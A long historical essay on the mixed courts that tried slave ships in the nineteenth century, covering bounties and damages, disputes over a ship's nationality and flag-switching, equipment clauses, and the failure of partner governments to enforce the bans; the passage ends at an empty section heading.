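Under the treaty, an owner could claim £5 for each day of delay to a ship of 100 to 120 tons, and £15 for one of 271 to 300 tons. He could also claim a shilling a day to feed each captive, five per cent on the capital tied up in the cargo, and compensation for any captives who died beyond the number normal for such a voyage. If he had lost the captives altogether, he could claim their price at the port where he had meant to sell them, less selling costs and an allowance for the usual deaths.

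If a court released a hypothetical Spanish ship of 150 tons with 300 captives after sixty days, the captor would owe £360 for delay, at £6 a day, and £900 for the captives' food. That comes to £1,260 before anything the court added for deaths or damage. If the court had condemned the ship, the bounty at the 1824 rate would have been £3,000. On those figures alone, seizing the ship would pay on average if the chance of condemnation was above 30 per cent. The 1830 bounty cut would have raised that threshold to 46 per cent.

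A commander needed better odds than that, because he shared the bounty with his crew but was personally liable for any damages. The British government usually paid part or all of an award, but he could not count on it. In 1826 Commodore Bullen caught a Brazilian ship that had papers for 550 captives but carried none, and sent it to Freetown with little hope of a condemnation. He was watching seven more Brazilian ships at Whydah, a slaving port in West Africa. He wrote that he dared not seize them until the court had decided the first case, "owing to the immense personal risk I should incur".

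The liability was meant to protect lawful shipping, and Bullen's caution suggests that it restrained captors. It also gave them a reason to oppose landing sick captives, because a captor might have to pay the captives' full price if the court later restored the ship and they were no longer on it.

Even after captors could seize empty slavers, Brito notes, the bounty gave officers a reason to wait until the captives were aboard. A Spanish slaver's passport allowed five captives for every two tons, so a fully loaded ship was worth £12.50 a ton in bounty at the 1830 rate, compared with £4 a ton if the captor took it empty.

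### Two ships that Freetown restored

Of the 447 ships the Freetown courts had tried by the end of 1841, only 22 were restored to their owners. Haslam (2016), in *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, examines two restorations in which both the slaver and the captor had broken the rules.

HMS *Bann* seized the Portuguese ship *Sinceridade* on 3 December 1822 with 123 captives aboard. The ship had no royal passport and had loaded outside the area where Portugal could still trade. But the *Bann* had caught it about eight miles south of the equator, where the treaty did not allow a seizure, so the court had to restore the ship. At least half the captives were already ashore because they were so ill. The British arbitrator persuaded the parties not to insist on their return, and the court left compensation for them to the two governments. Britain then told Portugal that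 an illegal trader deserved no compensation, but that a court should not condemn a ship taken outside the treaty's limits. Portugal did not object, and Britain treated its silence as consent.

The *Activo* case was harder. HMS *Atholl* seized this Brazilian ship south of the equator on 1 February 1826, with 163 captives aboard. Unusually, six of the captives gave evidence in court, and they established that the traders had bought all of them north of the equator, where the trade was illegal. The captives were still on the ship in late April, short of provisions and afraid that the court would not free them. Over two or three days they rose up and escaped to shore.

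The captor asked for the captives' return, and Kenneth Macaulay, the acting governor, refused. The court then ordered the ship and the captives restored to the owner, and this time the parties would not agree to let the captives stay. Macaulay again refused to return them. On 1 July, 150 days after the capture, the court awarded the owner his legal costs and compensation for the damage to his ship, but made payment for the delay and the lost captives conditional on both governments' approval.

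Lawyers in London advised in January 1827 that reaching British soil at Freetown had not made the captives free, and that Macaulay should have sent them back. Under the treaties, a captive's freedom depended on whether the ship had been captured legally, even when nobody disputed that the slaver had broken the law. The people from the *Activo* kept their freedom because they had escaped and an official would not return them.

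### Ships and crews that went back to slaving

Slave traders bought back many of the condemned ships at auction, since these already had the right design and equipment. Britain responded with a break-up clause, which required the authorities to dismantle condemned ships instead of selling them whole. Spain accepted one in 1835. Until then, the two governments, and the British captors who received Britain's share, could profit from selling a ship to another slave trader.

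The courts also had no criminal power over the crews. Some sailors went home for trial. The British sent the crew of the *Diligente* to Lisbon, for example, after the Freetown court condemned the ship in 1838. Others fled, or their captors let them go in port. In 1841 the Freetown commissioners proposed holding crews until their own governments could punish them, but Palmerston replied that there was no legal authority for it. The commissioners persisted, complaining that the men were "invariably thrown loose on the coast" and helped to man other slave ships.

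It is uncertain why Britain and its partners left out criminal punishment. Brito cites the historian Lauren Benton, who suggests that British abolitionists had seen the government pardon too many convicted slave traders and expected seizing ships to achieve more. Partner governments might also have refused to let a court with a foreign judge imprison their subjects, though they had already agreed to let it take their subjects' property.

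The Portuguese treaty of 1842 went further. The British government's lawyers read it as allowing the mixed courts to hold crews until the crews' own authorities collected them. The treaty also provided for the trial and punishment of a condemned ship's owner, and of anyone with an interest in its equipment or cargo, unless they could prove they had taken no part in the offence. But national courts still conducted the trials, and they did not have to agree with the mixed courts. Brazilian criminal courts had already acquitted sailors whom the mixed court at Rio had declared guilty of piracy.

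## Deciding which treaty covered a ship

Each mixed court applied a single treaty, so its judges could condemn a foreign ship only if they found that it belonged to subjects of the partner state. By 1838, Britain's treaties with Spain and Brazil banned slaving everywhere, but its treaty with Portugal still banned it only north of the equator. In 1835 Spain had also accepted an equipment clause, which allowed the court to condemn ships fitted out for slaving even if they had no captives aboard. Portugal did not accept an equipment clause or a ban south of the equator until 1842.

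The table shows what these differences meant for a slaver that a British warship caught in 1838.

| Ship's nationality | Captives aboard, north of the equator | Captives aboard, south of the equator | Fitted out, no captives yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Condemn | Condemn | Condemn |
| Brazilian | Condemn | Condemn | Restore (the courts changed this in 1839) |
| Portuguese | Condemn | Restore, unless the chase began north of the equator | Restore |
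| French or American | No mixed court | No mixed court | No mixed court |

According to Martinez, many trials in these years depended on where the ship had been sailing and whether it was really Portuguese or Spanish. The place of capture was usually easier to establish, since the captor had to swear to the latitude and longitude. Nationality was harder, because the owner had chosen most of the evidence that the captor found on board.

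### Flags, papers and owners

Slavers often carried more than one flag and set of papers, although the law of nations forbade it. Martinez gives the example of a ship with both French and Portuguese flags. Its master could show the Portuguese flag to a French warship, which had no treaty right to search Portuguese ships, and the French flag to a British or Portuguese warship.

Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1845* describes the papers carried by the 30 ships that the Freetown courts tried that year. Of the 21 ships that came before the Anglo-Brazilian court, 16 had passports from Brazilian ports and five had none. Of the nine that came before the Anglo-Spanish court, five had passports from Cuba or Majorca, two had old Portuguese passports issued in Lisbon, and two had no official papers. Some slavers captured that year carried Portuguese, American,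 French or Buenos Aires flags in addition to their own.

Where a ship was built was also a poor guide to which treaty covered it. American yards had built 17 of the thirty, but the courts tried every one as Brazilian or Spanish.

The judges started with a ship's flag and papers. If the papers looked forged or irregular, the judges could refuse the ship the protection of the flag it claimed. They could also look beyond papers that were in order, using two rules that British admiralty courts had applied in wartime to enemy merchants who hid their property under neutral flags.

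The judges used two rules to decide a ship's nationality. Under the first, a ship had the nationality of its owner, which was determined by where he lived and did business, regardless of where he was born. Under the second, its nationality depended on its course of trade, meaning the ports it sailed between and the country whose commerce it served. A ship based in Havana and supplying Cuba might count as Spanish even if its master had a Portuguese passport. The judges got the facts they needed for both rules from the answers to the registrar's standard questions.

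The rule about owners did not always favour the captor. A Spaniard who had really moved his home and business to Lisbon would have counted as Portuguese. But a false address was harder to maintain than a false flag, because the sailors who gave evidence might know where the owner lived.

### The *Maria da Gloria*

In 1833 a British warship captured the *Maria da Gloria*, a slaver with a Portuguese flag and papers, south of the equator. *The Slave Ship ‘Maria da Gloria’ and the Bare Life of Blackness* (Jean 2020) gives the number of captives as 423. The Bodleian's *Account of the capture of the slaver 'Donna Maria da Gloria'* is dated June 1833, but the capture was probably several months later, because Denman, who commanded the prize crew, spent only four months on board and the case ended in March 1834.

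Denman took the ship to Rio. The mixed court there was by then Anglo-Brazilian and could condemn the ship only if it was Brazilian. The court decided that the ship was Portuguese and rejected the case. The only remaining court for Portuguese ships was at Freetown, so the prize crew sailed the captives back across the Atlantic.

At Freetown the captives spent another two months on board in the harbour, according to the Bodleian catalogue's summary, which is drawn from F. H. Rankin's book about a visit to the colony. British officers moved some of the sick off the ship, and a naval surgeon treated them. Both of Portugal's seats on the court were vacant, so two British officials, William Smith and H. W. Macaulay, tried the case alone. If the ship was Portuguese, the place of capture decided the case. Smith and Macaulay restored the ship and the captives to the ship's owner.

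By 9 April 1834 the ship had left for a third crossing. "As men," Smith and Macaulay wrote to Palmerston that day, "our feelings have been greatly distressed" at watching it go. They hoped the case would help Britain get a treaty with Portugal that covered every latitude. Britain got that treaty eight years later.

Jean counts at least 114 deaths among the 423 captives, more than a quarter. The restoration returned the survivors, at most 309 people, to the trader.

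The voyage was probably unlawful even for a Portuguese ship. Portugal had kept the right to trade in slaves south of the equator only for its own possessions, and Brazil had stopped being one a decade earlier. But the owner claimed damages from the captor, and the place of capture protected him, as it had protected the owner of the *Sinceridade*. Palmerston wrote to the British minister in Lisbon on 7 October 1834 that the voyage had been "undertaken in fraud, and defended by perjury". The owner had escaped only because the capture took place where "the strict letter of the Treaty" did not allow it.

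The next day Palmerston sent the commissioners at Rio his correction. The ship's owner was a merchant living in Rio, so under the rule about owners the ship was Brazilian, whatever its flag. If the Rio court had applied the rule, it would have had clear grounds to condemn the ship, and the second and third crossings would not have happened.

In November 1835 the commissioners reported that Brazil's government agreed with the rule. Neither letter could help the captives, because the courts' decisions were final.

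The separate treaties were partly at fault. One court could judge Brazilian ships and the other Portuguese ones, but no court could weigh all the evidence and decide whether the *Maria da Gloria* was Brazilian or Portuguese. The Freetown judges sympathized strongly with the captives and had no Portuguese colleague to satisfy, yet they still ruled against the British captor. A better rule on nationality at Rio would have solved this problem, but better judges would not have.

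### Portuguese flags and Spanish owners

Four years later the Freetown judges were applying the rule to Spain. In August 1838 the British commissioners reported the case of the *Opposição*, a schooner with a Portuguese flag and papers. Its owner had fitted it out for slaving, but a Portuguese ship in that condition would have gone free. The court looked at where the owner lived and did business, decided that the ship was Spanish, and condemned it. Martinez quotes the court's statement of the rule, which is almost word for word the one Palmerston had sent to Rio.

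On 12 October the court also condemned the *Diligente*, a Portuguese-flagged brig, as Spanish. The judgment discusses earlier cases and fills about eight pages of the printed parliamentary papers. That was unusually long, so the judges presumably expected an objection. The crew went to Lisbon to stand trial under Portuguese law. It was technically consistent for the British to treat the ship as Spanish and its sailors as Portuguese, because the ship's nationality depended on its owner and the sailors had their own. But Portugal was being asked to punish men for sailing in a ship that a court had just ruled was not Portuguese.

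The case of the *Sirse*, another ship with Portuguese colours and papers, came in December. The commissioners wrote that there could be "no doubt" about its slaving equipment, but that the equipment mattered only if the ship was Spanish. They concluded from its course of trade that it was Spanish, and condemned it.

These decisions made it riskier for traders to rely on Portuguese papers and gave naval officers a reason to seize ships they would otherwise have had to leave alone. An officer who detained an empty ship under the Portuguese flag still risked the court deciding that it was not Spanish. Denman took that risk in June 1840, when he was commanding HMS *Wanderer* and seized a Portuguese-flagged schooner at the Gallinas, a slaving district south of Freetown, because he suspected it was Spanish property. Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Mixed Court report on seized 'São Paolo de Loando'*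 shows how quickly the court could decide such a case. Denman captured the ship on 3 June, and the Anglo-Spanish court opened proceedings on the 11th and condemned it on the 18th.

By 1841 the courts routinely tried ships under a different nationality from that of their flag. Figures in the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1841* imply that eight of the 22 ships condemned that year flew the Portuguese flag, but seven of them were tried as Spanish and one as Brazilian. Only the *Formigo* was tried as Portuguese.

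Portugal had a fair objection to the procedure. An Anglo-Spanish court could decide that a ship with Portuguese papers was not Portuguese, even though no Portuguese official sat on the court and the British captor stood to gain from that decision. But Portuguese papers were sometimes unreliable. British commissioners at Havana reported that the Portuguese consul there was supplying them to slavers, and after Britain complained, Portugal withdrew his authority and declared his documents invalid. If the courts had accepted every passport, one consul could have exempted much of Cuba's slave trade from the Spanish treaty.

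The courts had a stronger claim to jurisdiction when the flag state denied that a ship was its own. In 1839 British officers brought two American-flagged slavers, the *Eagle* and the *Clara*, to New York. The United States government refused to exercise jurisdiction because its Attorney General had concluded that both were really Spanish, and the mixed court at Freetown then condemned them. Around that time the court also condemned other American-flagged ships as Spanish, and Martinez notes that this caused surprisingly little reaction.

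### How traders changed flags

Traders may have responded to changes in the treaties as well as to the courts. Martinez used the database of slave voyages to chart where slave ships were registered between 1815 and 1865. After Spain agreed in 1835 that empty slave ships could be condemned, voyages under the Spanish flag fell noticeably and those under the Portuguese flag rose sharply. She warns that nobody has proved that the treaty change caused this shift. The slave trade was growing overall at the time, and other things may have made the Portuguese flag attractive.

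The database lacks the flag for many voyages, and some countries kept better records than others. Ships that ended up in court are probably overrepresented because court records were one of the database's sources. A ship with several flags may appear under only one of them.

Even so, the treaty change probably caused much of the shift. Of the eleven ships bound for the Cuban trade that the Freetown courts condemned in 1841, seven had left Havana under the Portuguese flag and four used the Spanish one. The difference between the two treaties explains why ships leaving a Spanish port to supply a Spanish colony needed Portuguese papers, whereas growth in the trade would explain only why more ships left Havana. The navy had caught the condemned ships, so they may not represent the whole Cuban trade, but they show traders using the flag in the way Martinez's chart suggests.

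France and the United States stayed outside the courts for most of this period. Few slavers used the French flag after France agreed to searches in 1831, even once the right of search ended in 1845. The American flag was more useful to them because the United States did not allow British searches until 1862, and for many years American law did not cover slavers that had no captives aboard yet. Ships could therefore reach Africa under the American flag and change flags when the captives came aboard. At Cape Mount in January 1845, the American crew of the *Atalanta* left by one side of the ship as captives boarded from the other.

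Traders could also give up a flag when it stopped protecting them. The Freetown commissioners thought that slavers had returned to the Brazilian and Portuguese flags because so many American-flagged ships were seized in 1840. Britain began seizing Portuguese slavers under its own statute in 1839, and in 1842 Portugal signed a treaty that applied at every latitude and required Portugal to punish slave traders. According to the naval history site pdavis.nl, Portuguese slavers then stopped using their national flag, and Spanish slavers did the same after Spain passed a severe criminal law in March 1845.

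The figures for 1845 broadly fit this account. Commodore Jones, who commanded the British squadron off West Africa, listed 75 slavers that his ships had detained or destroyed between 1 January and 9 December. By their flags and papers, 37 were Brazilian, ten Spanish and only two Portuguese. Another 22 had neither. All nine Spanish ships that the Freetown court tried that year had been captured by the end of May. The commissioners hoped this meant the Cuban trade was shrinking, though some of its ships may have stopped sailing as Spanish.

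A ship without a flag had no government to protest if a British officer boarded it, and British vice-admiralty courts could condemn it. The owner might lose his ship with or without a flag, so he needed another reason to give up its nationality. Martinez suggests that traders wanted to avoid criminal punishment in their home countries. Her Majesty's Commissioners wrote in 1845 that traders wanted to avoid the mixed courts, whose proceedings could expose the people behind a voyage. Officials there questioned the witnesses, and Parliament later printed the evidence. A vice-admiralty court questioned witnesses only if someone contested the case, and even then the evidence was not usually printed.

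Both explanations could be true, and either would have reduced the mixed courts' work. If a crew threw the papers overboard and nothing else linked the ship to a treaty partner, no mixed court could try it. In 1845 the vice-admiralty court at Freetown condemned ten ships in the Brazilian trade that had no papers or other proof of nationality. The commissioners had heard that Spain intended to start prosecuting the crews of condemned Spanish slavers. They welcomed the idea but expected it mainly to lead more crews to destroy their papers.

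## Condemning ships with no captives aboard

Under the treaties of 1817 and 1818, the judges could condemn a ship only if it had captives aboard when a warship stopped it. They therefore could not condemn a slaver that had crossed the Atlantic with shackles, planks for a slave deck and water for hundreds of people if it had not yet taken captives aboard. Over the next 25 years, the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal each agreed to let the courts condemn ships on the evidence of their equipment. Brazil did not agree, but British judges applied the rule to its ships.

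### Safe until loading

The Dutch treaty of 1818, printed in *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, barred naval officers from detaining any ship "not having slaves actually on board". The instructions that officers carried under the Spanish and Portuguese treaties also forbade them to detain a ship without captives "on any account or pretence whatever".

A slave ship could therefore wait at anchor, in full view of a warship, while dealers on shore collected captives for it. The officer could seize the ship only after the captives were aboard.

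The rule also gave crews a reason to get rid of captives when a warship came into sight, because the officer had to let the ship go if his search party found none aboard, whatever else it found. According to pdavis.nl, crews often landed captives in a hurry or even threw them overboard.

Spain and Portugal had an obvious interest in such a rule, because it kept British officers from seizing their ordinary merchant ships on suspicion. Using equipment as evidence also posed a legal difficulty, because Portugal still allowed slaving south of the equator, and Spain did until 1820. A Portuguese ship on its way to load captives lawfully in Angola would have carried the same shackles and planks as one going to load them unlawfully at Whydah. The equipment showed that the ship was a slaver, but whether the voyage was lawful depended on where it would load. Equipment became much better evidence once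 a country had banned the whole trade. The Dutch had done so before they signed their treaty, and they were the first to accept an equipment clause.

### Captives put ashore before the search

Britain first dealt with crews who put their captives ashore just before a search and then carried on with the voyage. It signed almost identical articles with Spain on 10 December 1822, the Netherlands on 31 December and Portugal on 15 March 1823. The governments had found "by experience" that slavers were doing this, so they agreed that the courts would condemn a ship if there was "clear and undeniable proof" that it had taken even one captive aboard for illegal trade during the voyage on which a warship caught it.

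This removed the legal advantage of emptying the hold, at least when somebody could prove it. An officer who had watched a crew land people in canoes now had a case. If the crew had done it out of sight, he needed a witness. The proof also had to be "undeniable", which was a demanding standard in a court that took most of its evidence from the slaver's own men.

The articles did not cover ships that had not yet taken captives aboard. (The timeline on pdavis.nl describes the Portuguese articles of 1823 as an equipment clause, but the text in *Treaty concerning the slave trade* doesn't mention equipment.) Portugal did not accept an actual equipment clause for another nineteen years.

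### The Dutch list of 1823

The Netherlands accepted a clause allowing ships to be condemned for their equipment on 25 January 1823, less than four weeks after signing the article on landed captives. The clause listed nine kinds of equipment. Portugal's treaty of 1842, printed in The Gazette, used the same list with some changes and a tenth item.

| Equipment | Dutch article, 1823 | Portuguese treaty, 1842 |
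|---|---|---|
| Hatches | Open gratings instead of closed hatches | The same |
| Partitions in the hold or on deck | More than a trading ship needs | More than a ship in lawful trade needs |
| Spare planks | Already fitted as a second deck, or ready to lay as one | Fitted for laying as a second deck or slave deck |
| Restraints | Shackles, bolts or handcuffs | The same |
| Water | More than a merchant crew needs | The same |
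| Water casks | An unreasonable number, unless customs papers show they are for palm oil | An extraordinary number, unless customs papers show they are for palm oil or other lawful goods |
| Mess tubs | More than the crew needs | The same |
| Boilers | Two or more copper boilers, or one too large for the crew | More than one boiler or other cooking apparatus, or one too large for the crew or made so that it can be enlarged |
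| Food | Too much rice, manioc flour or maize, not listed as cargo | Too much of any food, not listed as cargo |
| Mats | Not on the list | More than the crew needs |

Each item was useful on a ship that would have to hold, feed and water several hundred people. Gratings let air into the hold, and the spare planks made a second level for captives to lie on.

Before 1823 the captor had to find captives, but under the Dutch article any one of the listed items was *prima facie* evidence of slaving, meaning evidence that decides the matter unless the other side answers it. The master or owner could answer it with "satisfactory evidence" that the ship had been lawfully employed when the warship detained it. If neither could, the court had to condemn the ship.

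The Dutch article applied only to ships sailing or anchored within one degree (about 60 nautical miles) of the African coast, between 20 degrees north and 20 degrees south. It still did not cover an equipped slaver in the middle of the Atlantic. The limit protected ships on other routes, which might have had different reasons for carrying a lot of food and water.

For most of the items, the judges had to compare what a ship carried with their estimate of what a merchant crew would need. This was probably not very hard for water. If everyone aboard drank a gallon a day on a fifty-day crossing, a crew of 20 would need 1,000 gallons, and the same crew with 400 captives would need 21,000. A cautious merchant captain who carried double what his crew needed would still have less than a tenth of the larger amount.

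Restraints were different because the list set no minimum. Read literally, it required a captain who kept one pair of handcuffs for unruly sailors to prove that he was not a slave trader. He could probably prove it if he had a real cargo and nothing else on the list, but he had to go to Freetown to do so.

### Water casks and palm oil

Casks were the hardest item to judge. A merchant buying palm oil in West Africa needed many casks to carry it home, and these could hold as much water as a slave ship carried. Any rule that limits capacity rather than use, including a limit on computing power for AI, has to allow for lawful users who need the same equipment.

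The treaties let a palm-oil merchant account for extra casks before his ship left port. He gave the customs house security, a financial guarantee, that he would use the casks only for oil. The customs house gave him a certificate, which the master showed to any officer who searched the ship. With the certificate, the casks did not count against the ship. A master without one could still try to prove that his voyage was lawful, but only in court.

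The certificate excused only the casks. Excess water was a separate item with no exception for palm oil, so a ship with valid papers could still be seized for carrying 20,000 gallons of drinking water, or for having a large boiler or a slave deck. A slaver that obtained a certificate by fraud still had to get the rest of its equipment past the search.

Fraud was possible because the certificate came from the port where the voyage began. For a ship sailing from Havana, that meant trusting officials in a town that depended on the slave trade. But an owner who made a false declaration now risked losing the security he had pledged.

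An invented example shows how certificates could reduce wrongful condemnations. Suppose warships stop 50 slavers and 50 palm-oil traders, all with far more casks than their crews need. If casks alone were conclusive, the court would condemn all 100 ships, including the 50 lawful ones. Now suppose that 45 of the traders have certificates, and that five slavers have obtained them by fraud. The presumption then applies only to the ships without certificates, which are 45 slavers and five traders. If three of those traders can prove their business is lawful, the court condemns two lawful ships, and at most five slavers escape. In practice fewer would escape, because some of the five would have other items on the list.

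Missing a slaver did far more harm than condemning an innocent ship. In this example, two merchants lose their ships and cargoes with no right of appeal, but if the five missed slavers carry 400 people each, 2,000 people are taken across the Atlantic in chains. A court should therefore have accepted quite a few false condemnations to catch one more slaver. The partner governments had reason to weigh the mistakes differently, because the merchants were their subjects and could complain to them, while the captives could not.

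### Nine years to persuade Spain

Britain soon offered the Dutch article to Spain. According to *The treaty of 1835* (2009), the Duke of Infantado told the British minister in Madrid about a royal order of 1826 and asked whether Britain could suggest other ways to suppress the trade. Spain had by then banned the trade everywhere, so the old difficulty about where a ship meant to load no longer applied. Canning proposed that Spain follow the Dutch example, but it still took nine years to get a treaty.

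Spain signed a treaty with Britain on 28 June 1835 that let officers seize a Spanish ship with no captives aboard if it had the usual slaving equipment, such as shackles, gratings, a false deck, surplus water casks and extra provisions. Britain ratified it on 29 July and Spain on 27 August, according to the record of UK Parliament's *Treaty between His Majesty and the Queen Regent of Spain*. Hansard reports that when Lord Glenelg presented the bill to carry out the treaty in March 1836, he told the Lords that it enlarged the search area by extending the latitude and longitude of the 1817 treaty.

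The Spanish treaty mattered far more than the Dutch one because Spanish ships supplied Cuba. According to pdavis.nl, the Anglo-Spanish court at Freetown tried 241 ships between 1819 and 1845, while the Anglo-Dutch court there tried 21. The new rule gave owners in the Cuban trade a reason to switch to the Portuguese flag, which protected ships without captives until Britain ended that protection.

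Other countries accepted equipment clauses without accepting a mixed court. France added one in 1833 to its 1831 search agreement, and Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to one in December 1841, but each country's own courts would judge its ships. A government could therefore agree on what counted as evidence even if it would not let a foreign judge decide the case.

### Portugal's stricter version

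Portugal's treaty of July 1842 was much harder on the owner than the Dutch article had been. He now had to produce "clear and incontestably satisfactory evidence" both that the ship had been on lawful business when the warship caught it, as before, and that the suspicious items "were needed for legal purposes on that particular voyage".

The second requirement would catch a slave ship that had taken on some legitimate cargo. Under the Dutch wording, its master could argue that he was lawfully employed at the time of the search, and he might have the cargo to prove it. Under the Portuguese treaty, he also had to explain how the spare deck and the oversized boiler related to that cargo.

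The treaty covered items the ship had carried earlier in the voyage as well as those still aboard. A crew could no longer expect to save the ship by throwing its shackles into the sea if someone had seen the shackles or would admit they had been aboard. The articles of 1822 and 1823 had already applied the same rule to captives.

Slaving equipment could count against even a ship with permission to carry slaves. The treaty let a Portuguese settler who was leaving Africa for good take up to ten household slaves to Portugal's Atlantic islands. The slaves had to be unconfined and clothed like Europeans, and the settler needed passports listing each of them by name. But if the ship had slaving equipment, the court was to condemn it and free the slaves, even if the passports were in order.

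The treaties also differed on whether owners could claim compensation when a court released a ship. Under the Dutch article of 1823 they could, because it did not mention damages and the rules of 1818 still applied. Portugal gave up this protection in 1842. If the captor found any item on the list, or proved that it had been aboard earlier, nobody with an interest in the ship or cargo could claim anything, "even though the Mixed Commission should not pronounce any sentence of condemnation".

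This changed the risk for a naval officer considerably. If a court released an empty ship of 150 tons after sixty days, the captor would owe £360 under the Dutch rules for the delay alone, at £6 a day. If the court condemned the ship, the bounty would be £600 at Britain's later rate of £4 a ton. On these figures alone, the seizure would pay on average only if the chance of condemnation was above 37.5 per cent. Under the Portuguese rules, a captor who had found one item on the list would owe nothing, so any chance of condemnation would make the seizure worthwhile.

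An officer could check for a boiler or a set of shackles before he seized a ship, but he could only guess whether a court would accept the owner's explanation. The Portuguese rule protected him if the equipment was there, even if he had misjudged the ship's purpose. It would have spared Commodore Bullen much of the worry that stopped him from seizing the ships at Whydah in 1826.

But an honest merchant now bore the loss from the mistake himself. If he had forgotten his certificate, he could lose two months and a season's trade, prove his innocence beyond dispute, and still receive no compensation. The remaining protection was also weaker. Portugal could still demand an inquiry into an officer who broke the treaty, but Britain had to punish him only if the breach was a "wilful transgression", a condition the Dutch treaty had not included.

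### Reading an equipment clause into the Brazilian treaty

Brazil never ratified an equipment clause, but in 1839 British judges began to read its treaty as covering ships with no captives aboard. They did so in the cases of the *Emprehendedor* at Freetown, where Brazil had no judge that year, and the *Maria Carlota* at Rio, where it had one.

The dispute concerned the convention of November 1826, which Parliament set out the next year in *An Act to carry into Execution a Convention*. The convention's first article made it unlawful, after three years, for Brazilians to be concerned in the slave trade "under any pretext or in any manner whatever", and declared doing so to be piracy. The second and third articles adopted Portugal's treaties of 1815 and 1817, together with their instructions to naval officers, as if the parties had copied them into the convention word for word.

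The first article supports the British reading. A man who fits out a ship with a slave deck and sends it to Africa for captives is surely concerned in the slave trade before anyone comes aboard. The second article also supports it, because it adopted the Portuguese treaties to regulate the trade "till the time of its final abolition". On this view, the rule about captives applied only while part of the trade was still lawful, and it lapsed with the complete ban in March 1830. The third article applied the old rules *mutatis mutandis*, that is, with any changes the new circumstances made necessary. The Portuguese regulations also required the judges to follow the "letter and spirit" of the treaties.

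The first argument for Brazil's side is that Brazil had agreed to the instructions as they stood, and they forbade officers to detain a ship with no captives aboard on any pretext. If the instructions had lapsed in 1830, it is hard to see how Britain could still rely on the right of search and the courts, which came from the same Portuguese treaties.

The first article also banned an activity without saying who could stop ships to enforce the ban. Sir William Scott had distinguished a ban from the right to enforce it in *Le Louis*, where he accepted that France had banned the trade but still returned the ship. Calling the trade piracy gave Britain a possible basis for seizing ships, since any navy could seize a pirate. But the same convention set up mixed courts with detailed limits on searches, which would have been odd if the parties had thought that British officers could treat Brazilian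 slavers as pirates.

Britain's other treaties also weakened its judges' position. The articles Portugal signed in March 1823 had extended the rule to ships that had carried captives earlier in the voyage. Those articles would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered ships that had never carried any. Britain had also asked the Dutch and the Spanish for a new agreement when it wanted them to give up their empty ships.

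In September 1817, Britain and Portugal signed a separate article, included in *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, that would apply once Portugal had banned the whole trade. The two governments would then adapt the convention "by common consent", and if they made no changes it would stay in force for another fifteen years. Brazil had taken over the Portuguese treaties, and its own complete ban began in 1830. On a natural reading, the old rules continued unchanged until 1845 unless both governments agreed to alter them. Judges could not consent on Brazil's behalf, so the Brazilian reading is the stronger one.

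### What the courts condemned

Most cases at Freetown soon involved empty ships. Of the 22 ships that the courts there condemned in 1841, only two had captives aboard. The *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1841* describes all ten ships in the Brazilian trade as "cases of equipment only", and the Anglo-Spanish court condemned the other ten empty ships. The courts therefore condemned half of that year's empty ships under a treaty that, on Brazil's reading, did not allow it.

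The Freetown courts restored no ships in 1841. Officers may have chosen their targets well, or owners may have found the presumption almost impossible to rebut. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

Over their whole existence, the mixed courts condemned at least 225 ships with no captives aboard. If each would have carried 400 people, the courts removed carrying capacity for 90,000. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed load. Captors found 423 people on the *Maria da Gloria* but only 123 on the *Sinceridade*. At 250 per ship, the total would be 56,250.

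The estimate is also not a count of people saved from slavery. The captives a condemned ship had come to collect were usually still held by dealers, and another ship could take them. If traders replaced three of every four lost voyages, condemning the 225 ships would have prevented the transport of 22,500 people rather than 90,000. Some of the ships might also have failed to complete their voyages anyway, and warships might have caught others later with captives aboard, whom a court would then have freed.

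One advantage of seizing a ship before it took captives aboard was that no captives spent weeks in its hold on the way to court or died there awaiting judgment.

### How traders changed their methods

Traders responded by reducing the time an equipped ship spent within reach of a warship. The British consul in the Cape Verde islands told the Freetown commissioners that small vessels were bringing captives to the islands from Bissau, Cacheu and elsewhere on the mainland. When dealers had collected enough people, a larger ship equipped for the ocean crossing came to fetch them. These larger ships cruised nearby instead of waiting in harbour, where a British warship might find them. Spanish ships reportedly exchanged signals with the Spanish consul before they anchored.

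The small vessels made only a short passage, so they presumably needed much less of the food, water and cooking equipment on the treaty lists. Officers also found them hard to reach, which is why a dealer at Bissau whom the commissioners called "the notorious Kyetan" used very small craft. He sent some of his captives to Cuba by way of the islands.

Other slavers took lawful work while they waited for captives. The commissioners heard that these ships got freight in the Cape Verdes more easily than British ships did, even though everybody knew they were slavers, and that the islands' government had hired some of them. A master carrying lawful cargo could show it to a search party as evidence of honest trade. The Portuguese treaty signed the following July required him to explain his ship's equipment as well.

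Traders could also send their supplies on a separate ship. In 1841 dealers set up three new slaving stations at the Gallinas, and an American vessel carried their agents and goods there. British officers had no right to search that vessel, and a slave ship that came later to load captives could carry less evidence of its purpose.

Changes in the wording of the treaties suggest other tricks. Negotiators in 1842 had evidently thought about boilers that a crew could enlarge after the search, cooking apparatus that was not strictly a boiler, and food other than rice, manioc flour and maize. They also added mats to the list. Because the list was fixed, officers knew what to look for, but so did shipowners, and adding an item required another treaty.

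## When partner governments would not cooperate

The mixed courts could act against a slaving voyage only if a warship caught the ship at sea. They had no power over the officials who let it sail, the dealers who sold the captives or the planters who bought them. Spain, Portugal and Brazil were supposed to stop those people under their own laws, and for decades they mostly did not. Martinez considers this failure a far more serious obstacle than anything the foreign judges did in court.

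### Departures, landings and sales

For many years, port officials at Havana cleared ships for Africa that were obviously equipped for slaving. The Freetown commissioners were still reporting the practice in April 1841. In 1836, more than fifteen years after the Spanish treaty took effect, a Havana newspaper ran an advertisement for newly imported Africans. Traders who got past the British patrols made little effort to hide their activities once they reached Cuban or Brazilian waters. They also had little reason to fear prosecution, because criminal courts routinely acquitted slave traders.

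The slave trade was profitable enough that investors could lose many ships and still make money. In January 1829 William Sharp Macleay, a British commissioner at Havana, studied an invoice from the *Firme*, a slaver that the mixed court had tried. According to Nelson, he calculated that an investor avoided a loss if one ship in three arrived safely, so the navy would have had to stop more than two voyages in three to make the trade unprofitable. A governor who prevented the sale of captives in Cuba could have made even the voyages that arrived unprofitable.

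Palmerston and many British naval officers believed that the authorities in Cuba and Brazil could end slave imports whenever they chose. When a new captain-general (Spain's governor of Cuba) promised in 1841 to enforce the treaties, Palmerston replied that he would judge the promise by whether the trade stopped. If it continued, the promise would be as "hollow and valueless" as those of earlier governors.

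### Why governors left the trade alone

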